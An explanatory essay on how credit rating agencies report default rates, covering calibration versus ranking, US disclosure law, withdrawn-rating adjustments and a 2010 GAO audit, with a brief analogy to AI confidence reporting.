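# What credit rating default-rate disclosures teach about mandated AI confidence reporting

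## Ratings, default rates and calibration

A credit rating is a letter grade that gives an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Companies, cities and governments raise money by selling bonds, which are promises to repay the money with interest on set dates. Few buyers can study every seller, so rating agencies assess the sellers and publish the results. The three largest agencies are S&P Global Ratings, Moody's and Fitch. Since June 2007, US law has required agencies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to publish how often the debts in each grade defaulted, which broadly means that the borrower failed to pay as promised. That record and the voluntary reporting that came before it are relevant to a newer demand that companies selling AI systems for uses such as hiring declare how often those systems are right.

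### What an agency does, and who pays it

AAA is the highest grade on the scale that S&P and Fitch use. Grades AAA, AA, A and BBB are called "investment grade", and BB, B, CCC, CC and C are called "speculative". Moody's labels the equivalent grades Aaa, Aa, A, Baa and so on. An agency can grade a borrower as a whole or one particular debt. S&P Global Ratings' *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* (2024) describes the usual process. The borrower asks for a rating, analysts study its accounts and meet its managers, and a committee votes on the grade. The agency then publishes the grade and monitors the borrower, raising or lowering the grade as the borrower's prospects change.

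Pension funds, insurers and mutual funds are the main readers of credit ratings, and many of them use ratings for more than information. According to *Securities And Exchange Commission* (2010), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the SEC began in 1975 to use ratings from recognized agencies to set how much capital securities dealers must hold against different debts. Other laws, investment guidelines and private contracts then adopted the same grades. A borrower just above one of these thresholds may therefore pay less interest than a borrower just below it, whatever investors think of the two.

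Rating agencies get most of their money under the issuer-pays model, in which debt issuers choose an agency and pay it for the rating. Moody's *Rating Symbols and Definitions* (2023) lists fees from $1,000 to about $5 million. This model lets anyone read the ratings for free, and issuers may show the agency they hire figures that the public never sees. But an agency that rates strictly may lose customers to a more lenient one. Some agencies charge subscribers instead, though S&P Global Ratings notes critics' argument that paying investors can also pressure an agency and that small investors cannot afford subscriptions. S&P separates the staff who negotiate fees from the analysts and has a committee decide each rating. These safeguards make it harder for one analyst to sell a rating, but the firm still depends on issuers for income.

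### Pools, tranches and CDOs

The ratings that failed most badly in the 2008 financial crisis were those of structured finance securities, a more complicated kind of debt. Suppose a bank has made $100 million of home loans. An arranger, typically an investment bank, sets up a company solely to buy those loans. The company pays for them by selling mortgage-backed securities to investors, who then receive the homeowners' monthly payments.

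The arranger sells the pool in layers, or tranches, that take losses in a fixed order. For example, a pool might have a senior tranche of $80 million, a middle tranche of $15 million and a bottom tranche of $5 million. If the loans lose $3 million, the bottom tranche absorbs all of it. If they lose $12 million, the bottom tranche loses its full $5 million and the middle one loses $7 million, while the senior investors are still paid in full. The senior investors lose money only if losses pass $20 million, and they accept a lower interest rate in exchange for this protection. A pool of ordinary loans can therefore produce a security with a AAA rating, and that rating amounts to an opinion about how large the losses on the whole pool could become.

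The middle tranches were harder to sell. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report to the US government, describes how bankers responded by buying BBB- and A-rated tranches from many mortgage deals, pooling them, and cutting the pool into new tranches. The result was a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, and the agencies rated most of its tranches AAA.

The justification was diversification, which depends on the tranches not failing together. Suppose a CDO holds 100 BBB tranches, each with a 5% chance of becoming worthless, and its senior layer loses money only if more than 20 of them fail. The chance of that is below one in ten million if the failures are independent, but 5% if all 100 tranches depend on the same housing market and fail together. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the tranches turned out to be highly correlated,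 and that everyone who kept the process going, including the agencies, earned fees that grew with the dollar volume sold. According to the commission's preliminary staff report, *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, most subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit histories) went into mortgage-backed securities, and most of those securities carried investment-grade ratings.

### Reading a default table

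To check its grades, an agency takes all the ratings outstanding on a start date, sorts them by grade, and follows them for a fixed period. Such a group is called a cohort. The default rate for a grade is the number of defaults in the period divided by the number of debts or borrowers in that grade at the start. The rate can change considerably depending on whom the agency counts and for how long. S&P Global's default study, published in March 2025, gives average one-year rates for companies since 1981: 0.05% for A, 0.14% for BBB, 0.56% for BB, 2.93% for B, and 26.12% for the CCC and C grades together.

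A default rate of 2.93% can't be judged good or bad without something to compare it with. Suppose an agency also stated in advance how likely the debts in each grade were to default within a year. The figures here are invented.

| Grade | Number rated | Stated chance of default | Expected defaults | Observed defaults | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 0.1% | 2 | 3 | 0.15% |
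| BBB | 2,000 | 0.5% | 10 | 24 | 1.2% |
| BB | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 52 | 5.2% |
| B | 500 | 8% | 40 | 96 | 19.2% |

The expected number of defaults is the number rated multiplied by the stated chance of default. In the A line, the agency expected two defaults and three occurred. This difference is almost no evidence that the stated chance was wrong, because an agency whose 0.1% was exactly right would see three or more defaults about a third of the time. The best grades are always hard to check because so few defaults occur in them.

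The BBB result is harder to attribute to chance. If debts defaulted independently, a true rate of 0.5% would produce 24 or more defaults less than once in 8,000 tries. But a recession hits many borrowers at once, so a single bad year is weaker evidence than this calculation suggests, and a careful reader would want several. BB debts also defaulted more than expected, at 2.6 times the expected number, as did B debts, at 2.4 times, with nearly one in five defaulting instead of the expected one in twelve.

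Forecasts are well calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 8% of the debts given an 8% chance of default do default. This agency's forecasts were poorly calibrated, since it expected 72 defaults and 175 occurred.

Yet its ranking was very good. The observed default rate rises at every step down the scale, from 0.15% to 19.2%. Discrimination is the ability to rank debts that default below debts that do not. If one defaulted debt and one surviving debt are picked at random from the invented table, the defaulter has the lower grade 85.6% of the time, counting a tie as half. The Gini ratio, which agencies favour, rescales that figure so that a random ranking scores 0% and a perfect ranking 100%. Here it is 71.2%. It would have been 68.6% if defaults had matched the expected column exactly, so the ranking score is slightly better even though defaults ran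 at more than twice the stated level. This can happen because the ratio depends on the order in which debts fail, and that order hardly changes if every default rate doubles.

S&P Global's one-year Gini ratio of 89.4% for 2024, against a weighted average of 82.9% since 1981, is therefore strong evidence of discrimination but almost no evidence about calibration. Ratings can also be well calibrated without discriminating at all. If an agency had put all 5,500 debts in a single grade and announced a 3.2% chance of default, it would have expected 176 defaults and seen 175. Its calibration would be nearly perfect, but its ratings would be useless to anyone choosing between two bonds. A reader picking the safer of two bonds needs discrimination, while a reader deciding what interest rate to demand, or how much capital to set aside against losses, needs the probabilities to be right.

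### Rankings or probabilities

Agencies do not usually supply two of the invented table's columns, the stated chance and the expected defaults. GAO reviewed the registered agencies' descriptions of their grades and found that the descriptions ranked the grades but did not indicate the actual degree of risk in any of them.

The agencies defend this on principle. S&P Global Ratings (2009) explained that its grades are mainly relative rankings, that it attaches no specific default probability to any of them, and that it judges their performance chiefly by whether lower grades default more often. It said that treating a grade's average past default rate as the probability that a debt with that grade will default is a misuse of its statistics, because default rates vary with the business cycle. According to S&P Global, 0.25% of companies with a B rating defaulted in 2007 and 10.87% in 2009, more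 than forty times the earlier rate. But in both years no grade had a lower default rate than the grade above it. More recently, S&P Global's *Defaults Down, Credit Quality Up* reports that corporate defaults fell 19% in 2025.

Moody's also has a practical objection to tying each grade to a fixed probability of default. The agency would have to downgrade many borrowers before every recession and upgrade them again soon afterwards. This would be very disruptive for investors, and Moody's doubts that it would make predictions over longer periods much better.

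This view has some merit. A grade that stays stable through a recession is useful to a pension fund that must sell whatever falls below BBB. But a pure ranking can hardly fail a calibration test, because it doesn't state an expected default rate. Whether 1% or 5% of BBB debts default, the ranking holds as long as BB debts do worse. An outsider who wants to test calibration has to find an expected rate elsewhere. Past averages are an obvious candidate, but S&P has warned against using them. Another is the table of "idealized" default rates that Moody's built in 1989 and has not revised. Moody's took the ten-year rates for four middle grades from corporate experience between 1970 and 1989, chose rates below the historical ones for the top two grades, and interpolated the rest. Some of its rating models use these numbers as inputs, but Moody's states that it does not intend them to match past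 or future results.

A Moody's rating also reflects how much investors would lose after a default. A debt with a 10% chance of default and a 10% loss if it happens has an expected loss of 1%, as does a debt with a 2% chance and a 50% loss. The two could reasonably share a grade while defaulting at very different rates, so a default table alone would make sound ratings look inconsistent.

The agencies do more than rank debt, however, and outsiders can check their additional claims. S&P Global Ratings intends each rating to mean roughly the same creditworthiness in every sector and period, and ties it to a level of economic stress that debt with that rating should survive. It expects default rates to be similar across sectors only over several business cycles, but several have now passed. According to an S&P Global investor fact book, the average five-year default rate was 0.34% for AAA companies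 over 1981–2024 and 3.49% for AAA structured finance securities over 1976–2024. The second figure includes mortgage securities from the crisis years, so it may overstate the risk of a AAA security issued today. Even so, AAA structured finance securities defaulted about ten times as often as companies with the same rating.

An agency could publish the average default rate it expects for each grade over a full cycle, with a range for good and bad years, instead of a fixed probability or nothing at all. Outsiders could then test calibration without forcing widespread downgrades in every recession.

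### The comparison with AI

For AI, a grade corresponds to a stated confidence, a default to an error, and a cohort to a test set (cases with known answers that the developer keeps aside for checking) or a log of what the system did in actual use. If a system attaches 90% confidence to 1,000 of its outputs, about 100 of them should prove wrong. If 250 do, the system is poorly calibrated at that level, even if its 99% outputs are reliably more accurate than its 90% ones. A rating agency rates other people's debts, though under the issuer-pays model it may be tempted to flatter a customer who might go elsewhere. An AI provider reports on the product it sells, and may also choose the test cases and decide what counts as an error. The AI case is easier in another respect, because a confidence of 90% is already a probability. It can fill the expected column that rating agencies leave blank, and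 statisticians have several ways to measure the gap between expected and observed rates.

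## What the law required agencies to publish, and when

Rating agencies published default rates for many years before any US law required them to. *Moody's Sees Record Junk Bond Defaults* (Los Angeles Times, August 1991) reported that Moody's had found a default rate of 11.4% for speculative bonds over the twelve months to July. Moody's expected 11.5% for the full year, which would have broken the post-war record of 10.9%, set in 1970 when the Penn Central Railroad and its 30 affiliates defaulted. A Moody's analyst told the paper that ratings are essentially "default forecasts", though Moody's has since been much more reluctant to tie a grade to a number.

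By the early 2000s Moody's was running an annual survey of corporate defaults around the world. Investment Executive's *Bond default rate declines again* reports the survey's finding that 34 companies with Moody's ratings defaulted in 2004, down from 80 in 2003 and 141 in 2002, and that the overall default rate fell to 0.7%. Moody's also gave a second count of 39, which added five companies whose ratings it had withdrawn (stopped maintaining) before the year began. Readers could see that the total depended on which companies Moody's counted, but only because Moody's chose to publish both figures.

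Outsiders who could pay for the data could also measure the agencies' performance themselves. The law professor Lynn Bai notes in *The Performance Disclosures of Credit Rating Agencies* (2010) that data vendors such as Bloomberg had collected and sold the underlying rating records since the 1990s. Almost every financial institution subscribed to Bloomberg, and its users could download the records into a spreadsheet. Thirteen years before the disclosure rules, Richard Cantor and Frank Packer's *The credit rating industry* (1994), published in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's quarterly, showed that ratings ranked default risk accurately but that the meaning of a given letter varied over time and between agencies. In other words, the ratings had good discrimination but unstable calibration.

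On December 23, 2004, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members are market regulators, released its *Code of Conduct Fundamentals for Credit Rating Agencies*. In clause 3.8, IOSCO asked each agency to publish, "where possible", enough about the historical default rates of its grades for readers to judge how each grade had performed and to compare agencies. Clause 3.5 covered the definition of default and the time horizon behind a rating.

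The code was voluntary. An agency could depart from it by explaining where and why it did so and how its own practice served the same ends, and IOSCO left investors and regulators to judge the explanation. Clause 3.8 also let an agency omit a historical default rate if it explained why the rate would be inappropriate, statistically invalid or misleading. This exception was sensible, since a default rate from two prosperous years is of little use. But it best fitted new kinds of mortgage security, which had the shortest histories and whose ratings most needed checking.

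### The 2006 Act and Exhibit 1

The U.S. Congress' *Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006* (2006), which became law on September 29 of that year, made publication a legal duty for agencies that registered with the SEC. Registration was voluntary, but the large agencies had little choice. The SEC's capital rules and similar rules counted only ratings from recognized agencies, and from 2007 an agency could be recognized only by registering.

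An agency's application had to contain "performance measurement statistics over short-term, mid-term, and long-term periods". Congress did not define the periods or specify which statistics to include. It required agencies to make the figures public and to update them within 90 days after the end of each calendar year.

An agency faced little legal risk from publishing poor figures. The SEC could censure, suspend or deregister an agency on several grounds, including a lack of the resources needed to produce ratings with integrity, but a bad default record was not one of them. Congress also provided that an agency's reports under the Act would create no private right to sue, though state regulators kept their power to pursue fraud.

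Congress gave the SEC 270 days to write the detailed rules, and the SEC (2007) issued them that June. In Exhibit 1 of the registration form, an agency had to report performance statistics for each grade, including historical default and downgrade rates up to the most recent year-end. It also had to define its grades and explain the inputs, time horizons and metrics behind the figures. A chief executive or someone of similar standing had to certify that the form was accurate "in all significant respects", and the agency had to make it public within ten business days of registration.

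At first, the SEC's form only repeated the wording of the Act, so each agency could decide how long "mid-term" was. Daniel Gallagher, then a senior SEC official, told Congress in *Reforming Credit Rating Agencies* (2009) that amendments in February 2009 introduced the now-standard periods of one, three and ten years.

### Did mandated disclosure fail before 2008?

The SEC (2007) registered the first seven agencies, including S&P, Moody's and Fitch, on September 24, 2007. The agencies had until October 8 to post their forms and public exhibits online. The mortgage market was already in trouble, and CFO magazine (2007) described the agencies as "still smarting" from criticism of their part in the subprime meltdown.

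The Act's first publication deadline fell in October 2007. The most recent year-end was then December 2006, so the first exhibits could leave out everything that happened to mortgages in 2007. Figures for 2007 were not due until the end of March 2008.

Before the duty to publish began, the agencies had already rated most of the securities that failed in the crisis, and a duty to publish can't improve an existing rating. The disclosure that failed before 2007 was voluntary, so it is a mistake to say that mandated disclosure failed to prevent the crisis.

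In explaining Exhibit 1, the SEC noted that agencies typically already produced reports of default and downgrade rates by grade, and it asked for those statistics. For Moody's or S&P, much of the new duty was to keep publishing what they already published. If Congress had passed the same Act in 2002, investors would probably have seen much the same tables, and it is hard to see why they would have acted on them differently. The years of voluntary reporting are still fairly good evidence about a mandate as loose as this one. They are much weaker evidence about a mandate that sets a common formula or penalizes agencies for bad results, because the agencies faced neither.

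### What the SEC left open

The SEC's rules for Exhibit 1 did not set a formula for the default rate, a definition of default or a standard layout. Before issuing the rules, the SEC had asked the public whether it should standardize the statistics. Three commenters, including the Investment Company Institute, which represents mutual funds, said yes because it would make agencies easier to compare. Moody's, S&P and several others said no. They argued that common measures were impractical because agencies used different rating methods and definitions of default, and that such measures could interfere with how agencies arrived at their ratings. The SEC decided that it was "not prepared to prescribe standard metrics at this time" and instead required each agency to explain its own.

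The fact that agencies define default differently is a weak argument against a common definition. If two agencies count different events as defaults, a reader can't compare their default rates, which is the best reason for a common definition. The worry that one would interfere with how agencies rate is stronger. An agency such as Moody's, whose grades also reflect losses after a default, might give those losses less weight if the public judged it only on default rates. But Moody's could have published a standard default rate next to its preferred measure and explained why the two differed.

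In the Act, Congress also barred the SEC and the states from regulating "the substance of credit ratings or the procedures and methodologies" behind them, and required the SEC's rules to be "narrowly tailored". Such a ban is reasonable, since a government that could dictate ratings might be tempted to improve its own. On a plain reading, the ban covers how an agency reaches a grade, not how it counts the BBB companies that later defaulted. The SEC did not mention the ban when it explained why it did not specify the measures.

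Even so, the Act gave agencies grounds to object to disclosure rules. When the SEC later proposed to make them publish rating histories, S&P and Moody's questioned its authority and argued that the proposal was not narrowly tailored. The SEC went ahead, relying on its general power to decide what records agencies must keep. The ban was probably a reason for caution rather than a real obstacle to a common formula. The SEC imposed one in 2014, after Congress had strengthened its powers.

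The SEC's tight deadline may well have been another reason it didn't standardize. The reason it gave was that commenters disagreed, and it called the deadline "very tight" when explaining why the rules had to take effect so quickly. But a definition of default that works for companies, cities and mortgage securities would take a good deal of negotiation.

The amendments of February 2009 closed part of the gap. They fixed the three periods and required separate statistics for each class of ratings in which an agency was registered, such as insurers or asset-backed securities. They also required transition statistics, which agencies usually present as a matrix. Each row is a starting grade, and the columns give the share of its ratings that ended the period in each grade, in default or withdrawn. In a matrix that Bai reproduces from Moody's 2010 filing, 73.73% of companies starting at B kept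 that grade, 6.55% fell to lower grades, and 14.87% had their ratings withdrawn.

Under the amended exhibit, every agency reported statistics over the same periods, but each still chose its own formula and definition of default. The SEC called these statistics "standardized". Bai, writing a year later, found that the rules imposed no standardization on them, which is closer to the truth. Agencies could also class the same issuer differently. Bai found that A.M. Best classed the insurer Unum as a corporate issuer, while S&P classed it as an insurance company, so its record would count towards a different table at each agency. The GAO audited differences of this kind in 2010.

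### Rating histories

In 2009 the SEC also began to require agencies to publish raw data in the form of rating histories. A rating history lists the first grade, each upgrade or downgrade, and any withdrawal, with dates. A reader who has enough histories and can tell which debts defaulted can calculate default rates by any formula, without needing the agencies to agree on one.

In June 2008 the SEC proposed that agencies publish the histories of all their outstanding ratings after six months. The amendments it adopted in February 2009 required only a 10% sample, and it kept consulting on the rest. The SEC's *Amendments to Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2009), published that December, kept the sample and added a second, much larger set of histories.

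| | 10% sample | Full histories |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings covered | A random 10% of outstanding issuer-paid ratings, in each class where the agency had issued at least 500 | All ratings first issued on or after June 26, 2007, whoever paid for them |
| Delay before publication | Six months | Twelve months if issuer-paid, otherwise 24 months |
| Main purpose | Statistical research over long periods | Comparing agencies' ratings of the same debt |

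The sample reached further back, because an agency had to draw it from all its outstanding issuer-paid ratings, however old. It was also large, with 463,061 rows in Moody's file alone. But it left out ratings that had been withdrawn. If an agency rated a mortgage security AAA in 2005, cut it to the bottom of the scale in 2008 and then withdrew the rating, the sample could not include it, because the rating was no longer outstanding in 2009. A cohort starting in 2006 would have kept it. Default rates calculated from the sample alone could therefore easily have made the agencies look better than they were.

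The SEC used an invented security to illustrate the purpose of the full histories. Agencies X and Y rate it AAA in August 2007, while agency Z rates it A. X lowers its rating to AA in March 2008 and to A in June. Y keeps its AAA rating until August, then lowers it directly to A. By the end of August, all three agencies rate the security A. The full histories show that, if A was the correct rating, Z rated it correctly a year before Y did. Neither a list of current ratings nor a table of average default rates would show this.

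The delays are meant to protect the income agencies earn from selling downloads of their ratings and access to past ones. The SEC gave subscriber-paid ratings the longer delay because agencies that depend on subscriptions had more revenue to lose. Commenters proposed delays ranging from none to 36 months, and one who favoured three months said even a rating that old was "extremely stale by market standards". The SEC asked for figures on the revenue agencies could lose, but nobody supplied any. Its staff gathered from talking to the agencies that sales of rating histories brought in little compared with their other rating services.

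The starting date is harder to defend. The SEC chose June 26, 2007, the day the Act took effect, because agencies had known since then that they were subject to the SEC's authority, and because an earlier date would have cost them more. Several commenters wanted the rule to cover every outstanding rating, and one proposed going back at least to the early 2000s. Two investor groups, including a Colorado public pension fund, objected that the SEC's date would leave out many of the structured finance securities that had contributed to the crisis. Another commenter said that the agencies already held the older data in digital form and could convert it cheaply. The SEC kept its date but acknowledged that the new data would take time to become useful for judging long-term performance. Nobody could calculate a ten-year default rate from the full histories until the summer of 2017, even for the earliest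 ratings.

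## How one record can yield several default rates

The SEC left some choices of formula and definition to each agency, and these choices can more than double a default rate. On January 1, 1996, 519 companies held a B rating from Moody's. The share that defaulted within ten years was 23%, 42% or 61%, depending on how one treats the companies whose ratings Moody's withdrew during that period.

### What counts as a default

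Japan Credit Rating Agency's *JCR Rating Matrices and Cumulative Default Rates* (2009) defines default as a borrower's inability to pay principal and interest as originally agreed, including when bankruptcy or similar proceedings make payment impossible. The definition does not mention distressed exchanges, in which a struggling company persuades its lenders to swap their debt for something worth less, often because the alternative is bankruptcy. S&P counts such a swap as a default if the company is in distress and the lenders get materially less than it promised them.

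Counting distressed exchanges as defaults more than doubles S&P's count. S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025) lists 145 corporate defaults in 2024, of which 59.3% were distressed exchanges. Without them the count would have been 59. The gap is at least as wide in private credit, where investment funds lend directly to companies. Alternative Credit Investor's *Rise in distressed restructurings may have ‘deferred’ private credit stress* (2026) puts the private credit default rate at 1.6% without distressed exchanges and 4.7% with them. In Morningstar's *Private credit defaults accelerating, led by distressed exchanges* (2026), such exchanges account for 94% of the rating group's private credit downgrades to default or selective default in the year to February 2026, though there were only 17.

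The wider definition is more useful to investors, who lose money either way. But applying it takes more judgment than identifying a missed payment. Analysts have to decide whether the company was in distress and whether the new terms were materially worse, and two of them could class the same swap differently.

Agencies must also decide how to count a company that defaults twice. S&P Global Ratings treats a company that emerges from default as a new one, so it can join a later cohort and be counted again if it defaults again. Repeat defaults are no longer rare, and they made up half of the defaults that S&P Global Ratings (2026) recorded in the first two months of 2026.

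### Withdrawn ratings

Agencies often withdraw ratings, mostly for harmless reasons. In *Measuring Corporate Default Rates*, Hamilton and Cantor (2006) examined 137,414 bond ratings that Moody's, their employer, withdrew between 1980 and 2005. In 97% of cases the bond had matured or the borrower had repaid or converted it early. When Moody's stopped rating a company altogether, those reasons covered only 76% of cases, and in another 21% the reason was unknown. A company that pays off its public bonds by borrowing privately can still default on the private loan.

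Over long periods, the withdrawn group becomes large. In S&P's averages for 1981–2024, 24.43% of companies that started with a B rating had defaulted ten years later, and 55.15% no longer had a rating. An agency must decide how to count the unrated companies in its default rate, just as an AI developer must decide how to count the cases its system declined to answer.

An invented cohort has 1,000 debts, all with the same grade. Over three years, 40 of them default and the agency withdraws the ratings of another 200, always at the end of a year.

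| Year | Still rated at start of year | Defaults | Withdrawn at end of year | Default rate for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 60 | 1.00% |
| 2 | 930 | 14 | 70 | 1.51% |
| 3 | 846 | 16 | 70 | 1.89% |

The simplest method divides all the defaults by the size of the cohort:

Simple rate = defaults ÷ ratings at the start = 40 ÷ 1,000 = 4.0%

This treats all 200 withdrawn debts as survivors. The agency could instead take them out of the cohort:

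Simple rate, withdrawals removed = defaults ÷ (ratings at the start − withdrawals) = 40 ÷ 800 = 5.0%

Each of the 200 debts kept its rating for at least a year and could have defaulted during that time, so assuming they left on the first day overcorrects.

A third method deals with this by working out a separate rate for each year, based only on the debts that still had a rating when the year began, and then chaining the yearly rates together. If *n* is the number of debts still rated at the start of a year and *x* is the number that default during it, then:

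Yearly rate *d* = *x* ÷ *n*

Chained rate = 1 − (1 − *d*₁) × (1 − *d*₂) × (1 − *d*₃)

Each bracket is the share of debts that survive that year, so the product of the brackets is the chance of surviving all three years. Here the product is 0.9900 × 0.9849 × 0.9811, or 0.9567, so the chained default rate is 1 − 0.9567, or 4.3%. A ten-year rate uses ten brackets.

Chaining changes the default rate only if the agency removes withdrawn debts. If it leaves them in, the three survival rates are 990/1,000, 976/990 and 960/976. Their product is 960/1,000, so the default rate is again 4.0%.

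Moody's uses a variant of the chained formula that counts a rating withdrawn during a year as half a rating for that year. This is sensible when withdrawals happen throughout the year. For the invented cohort it gives 4.5%, which is a little too high because the withdrawals all came at the end of the year.

The chained rate rests on the assumption that the withdrawn debts would have defaulted as often as those that kept their ratings. At those rates, the 60 debts withdrawn after the first year and the 70 withdrawn after the second would have added about three defaults by the end of the third year, for a total of 43 in 1,000, or 4.3%.

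The differences are much larger with real data over a longer period. Of the 519 B-rated companies in Moody's 1996 cohort, 121 defaulted within ten years and 322 had their ratings withdrawn. Hamilton and Cantor report a rate of 23.31% without adjustment and 42.26% with the chained adjustment. The cruder method of subtracting all the withdrawals from the cohort gives 121 ÷ 197, or 61.4%.

### Is the adjustment justified?

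Some analysts have objected that adjusting for withdrawals makes default rates too high. Suppose nine of the ten companies in a cohort leave for harmless reasons and the last one defaults in year ten. The adjusted rate for that year is 100%, compared with 10% if the other nine stay in the calculation. Hamilton and Cantor reply that the 100% figure is very unreliable because it depends on a single company, but not biased. They are right about the statistics, but a reader can tell that the rate is unreliable only if the agency publishes the number of companies as well as the percentage.

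A more serious worry is that companies whose ratings are withdrawn may be unusually weak or unusually strong. Hamilton and Cantor tested this in several ways. Moody's withdrew 9.88% of speculative-grade ratings in the year after a downgrade and 9.62% in the year after an upgrade, so bad news did not seem to make a withdrawal more likely. Model-based estimates of default risk rose slightly before a withdrawal, but they rose similarly for companies that kept their ratings. Hamilton and Cantor concluded that it was reasonable to treat withdrawals as random, and they reached the same conclusion in *Adjusting corporate default rates for rating withdrawals*, published in the Journal of Credit Risk.

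One of their tests, however, suggests that companies whose ratings were withdrawn were slightly weaker than those that kept their ratings, in which case even the adjusted rate would be a little too low. They compared companies whose ratings Moody's eventually withdrew with companies that began in the same grade and kept their ratings. After five years, the withdrawn group had lower average ratings in ten of the 19 starting grades and higher ones in none. The differences were small, usually a single notch, such as the step from Ba2 to Ba3.

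An investor who expects to hold B-rated debt for a full ten years should therefore use the chained, adjusted rate. The unadjusted rate suits someone whose borrowers are likely to repay early about as often as past borrowers did. Even then, it will be too low if the agency does not keep tracking companies after it stops rating them.

### Defaults after withdrawal

An agency can track withdrawn debts instead of assuming what happened to them. Suppose it does this for the invented cohort and finds that 30 withdrawn debts default before the end of the third year. It then counts 70 defaults in 1,000, and the simple rate rises from 4.0% to 7.0%.

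That is a severe case, because nearly a quarter of the debts withdrawn in the first two years went on to default. Hamilton and Cantor looked at 1,201 companies that had both defaulted and lost their Moody's ratings since 1980, and found that only 5% of the defaults came after the withdrawal. They warned, however, that an agency cannot easily follow a company that has moved to private borrowing. One agency told GAO that withdrawn ratings accounted for about 20% of the defaults in its statistics for companies, financial institutions and insurers. If the share were the same in the invented cohort, it would have 50 defaults and a default rate of 5.0%.

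A one-year default rate can reasonably leave out defaults by companies whose ratings were withdrawn before January 1, because those companies are not in that year's cohort. S&P Global Ratings leaves them out. Moody's continued to publish counts with and without them. For 2006, *Corporate Default and Recovery Rates, 1920-2006* (Hamilton, Ou and colleagues, 2007) lists 33 defaults including these companies and 30 excluding them. The question is harder to avoid for a ten-year rate, because a company whose rating is withdrawn in year four was in the cohort at the start. If the agency stops tracking that company, it will record it as a survivor even if it later defaults.

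Tracking can also change figures after they are published. In March 2026, S&P Global Ratings revised some of its past monthly totals after adding two defaults by companies it no longer rated.

### Which cohort, and which grade

An agency can report the default rate for its latest cohort or an average across many cohorts. In S&P Global Ratings' data, 3.39% of the speculative-grade companies in the 2005 cohort defaulted within three years, compared with 22.17% of those in the 2001 cohort. The average for 1981–2024 is 9.55%. A single cohort's rate shows how ratings performed under particular conditions. The average is a better guide when future conditions are unknown. If one agency reported its latest cohort and another its long-run average, the difference between their figures would mostly reflect the business cycle.

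The default rate also depends on how an agency averages its cohorts. Hamilton and Cantor average default rates across cohorts for each year since the cohorts formed, giving larger cohorts more weight, and then chain these averages into a cumulative rate. This lets a cohort that is only a year old contribute its first year. An agency that averages completed ten-year rates has to leave out every cohort from the last nine years, and those may include the ones with the highest default rates.

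The grade assigned to a default also depends on which date's rating is used. Moody's rated LTV Steel A in 1970, began downgrading it in 1982 and had cut it to B3 by August 1985, before the company defaulted in July 1986. LTV counts as an A-rated default if companies are grouped by their initial grade, but as a B-rated default in the January 1986 cohort. Yearly cohorts also miss LTV's short spells at A3, Baa2 and Ba3, because it held none of those grades on a January 1. Moody's switched its averages to monthly cohorts in its 2005 study to catch more of these changes.

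When an agency has rated a company for decades, the initial rating is weak evidence of whether the agency saw a default coming. Initial ratings are more informative for mortgage securities, which usually have much shorter lives. The SEC's form required default rates relative to initial ratings for every class, but GAO found only two agencies that reported them that way, and those two used different methods. One grouped every company by its initial rating and counted any default between 1983 and 2009. The other used only ratings outstanding at the start of the latest one-, three- and ten-year periods.

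### How broad the class is

Two agencies could use identical formulas and still produce figures that are hard to compare, because they rate different borrowers and an agency's overall default rate depends partly on where those borrowers are. In S&P Global Ratings' data for 2024, the default rate for speculative-grade companies was 5.13% in the United States and 1.22% in emerging and frontier markets. In 2002 the emerging-market rate was higher, at 17.26% compared with 7.24% in the United States.

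The SEC's classes did little to separate these effects. GAO noted that the class for asset-backed securities combined home mortgages, commercial mortgages, car loans, student loans and credit card debt, whose risks vary significantly. One registered agency, Realpoint, rated only commercial mortgage securities, so readers would learn little about which agency rated better by comparing its default rate with that of an agency covering the whole class. Readers could not easily sort the ratings into narrower groups either. Bai found that agencies did not disclose the locations of the companies they rated, and that most did not disclose their industries.

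### The 2010 audit

In September 2010, GAO published a review of the statistics that the ten registered agencies had filed for 2009, focusing on companies and structured finance. GAO concluded that users could not compare default rates across agencies. The table shows how many agencies used each method.

| Method for default rates | Companies | Structured finance |
|---|---|---|
| Single cohort, simple, withdrawals removed | 2 | 1 |
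| Single cohort, simple, withdrawals left in | 1 | 2 |
| Single cohort, chained, withdrawals removed | 2 | 1 |
| Average of cohorts, simple, withdrawals removed | 2 | 2 |
| By initial rating, simple, withdrawals left in | 0 | 1 |
| By initial rating, chained, withdrawals removed | 1 | 1 |
| Unclear | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 9 |

Each column adds up to nine because one agency was not registered to rate companies and another gave no default rates for structured finance. No more than two agencies used the same method in either column. The table leaves out some differences, such as two agencies' use of monthly cohorts.

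Transition rates varied in similar ways. Of the nine agencies that rated companies, four removed withdrawn ratings, four left them in, and one did not make its method clear. In GAO's example, 100 companies start at BBB, 25 have their ratings withdrawn, and the rest stay at BBB. The share keeping its grade is 75% with withdrawals left in and 100% with them removed. One agency also left defaults out of its transition rates. GAO did not name it, but the Moody's matrix that Bai reproduces has no column for defaults, and its rows add up to 100% without one.

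Four agencies published percentages without the number of ratings behind them. A default rate of 20% could mean one default among five ratings or 10,000 among 50,000, and only the second would be strong evidence. Each agency's total number of outstanding ratings might have helped, but these totals were also inconsistent because some agencies counted borrowers, some counted individual debts and some counted both.

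GAO then tried to calculate comparable statistics itself from the 10% samples of rating histories, which seven agencies had published. It gave six reasons why this was impossible:

1. Some files lacked the information needed to piece together a complete rating history.
2. Some did not identify the type of rating. In one file, GAO could not tell ratings of companies from ratings of individual debts.
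3. Some histories had no clear beginning. In three agencies' files, they did not always start with the initial rating.
4. No agency published a codebook explaining what its columns meant, and GAO had to contact several agencies to find out.
5. Some files left out defaults. One agency did not treat default as part of its rating scale, so its file contained none at all.
6. The sampling rules did not ensure a representative sample. Two agencies sampled from a list of borrowers and two from a list of ratings, and none of the five that GAO asked about upkeep drew a fresh sample as old ratings expired.

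The missing defaults are the most damaging of these faults, because without them no one could calculate a default rate from that agency's file. A missing codebook, by contrast, is easy to fix. Better formatting would not have restored the withdrawn ratings, whose absence GAO counted as a sampling problem.

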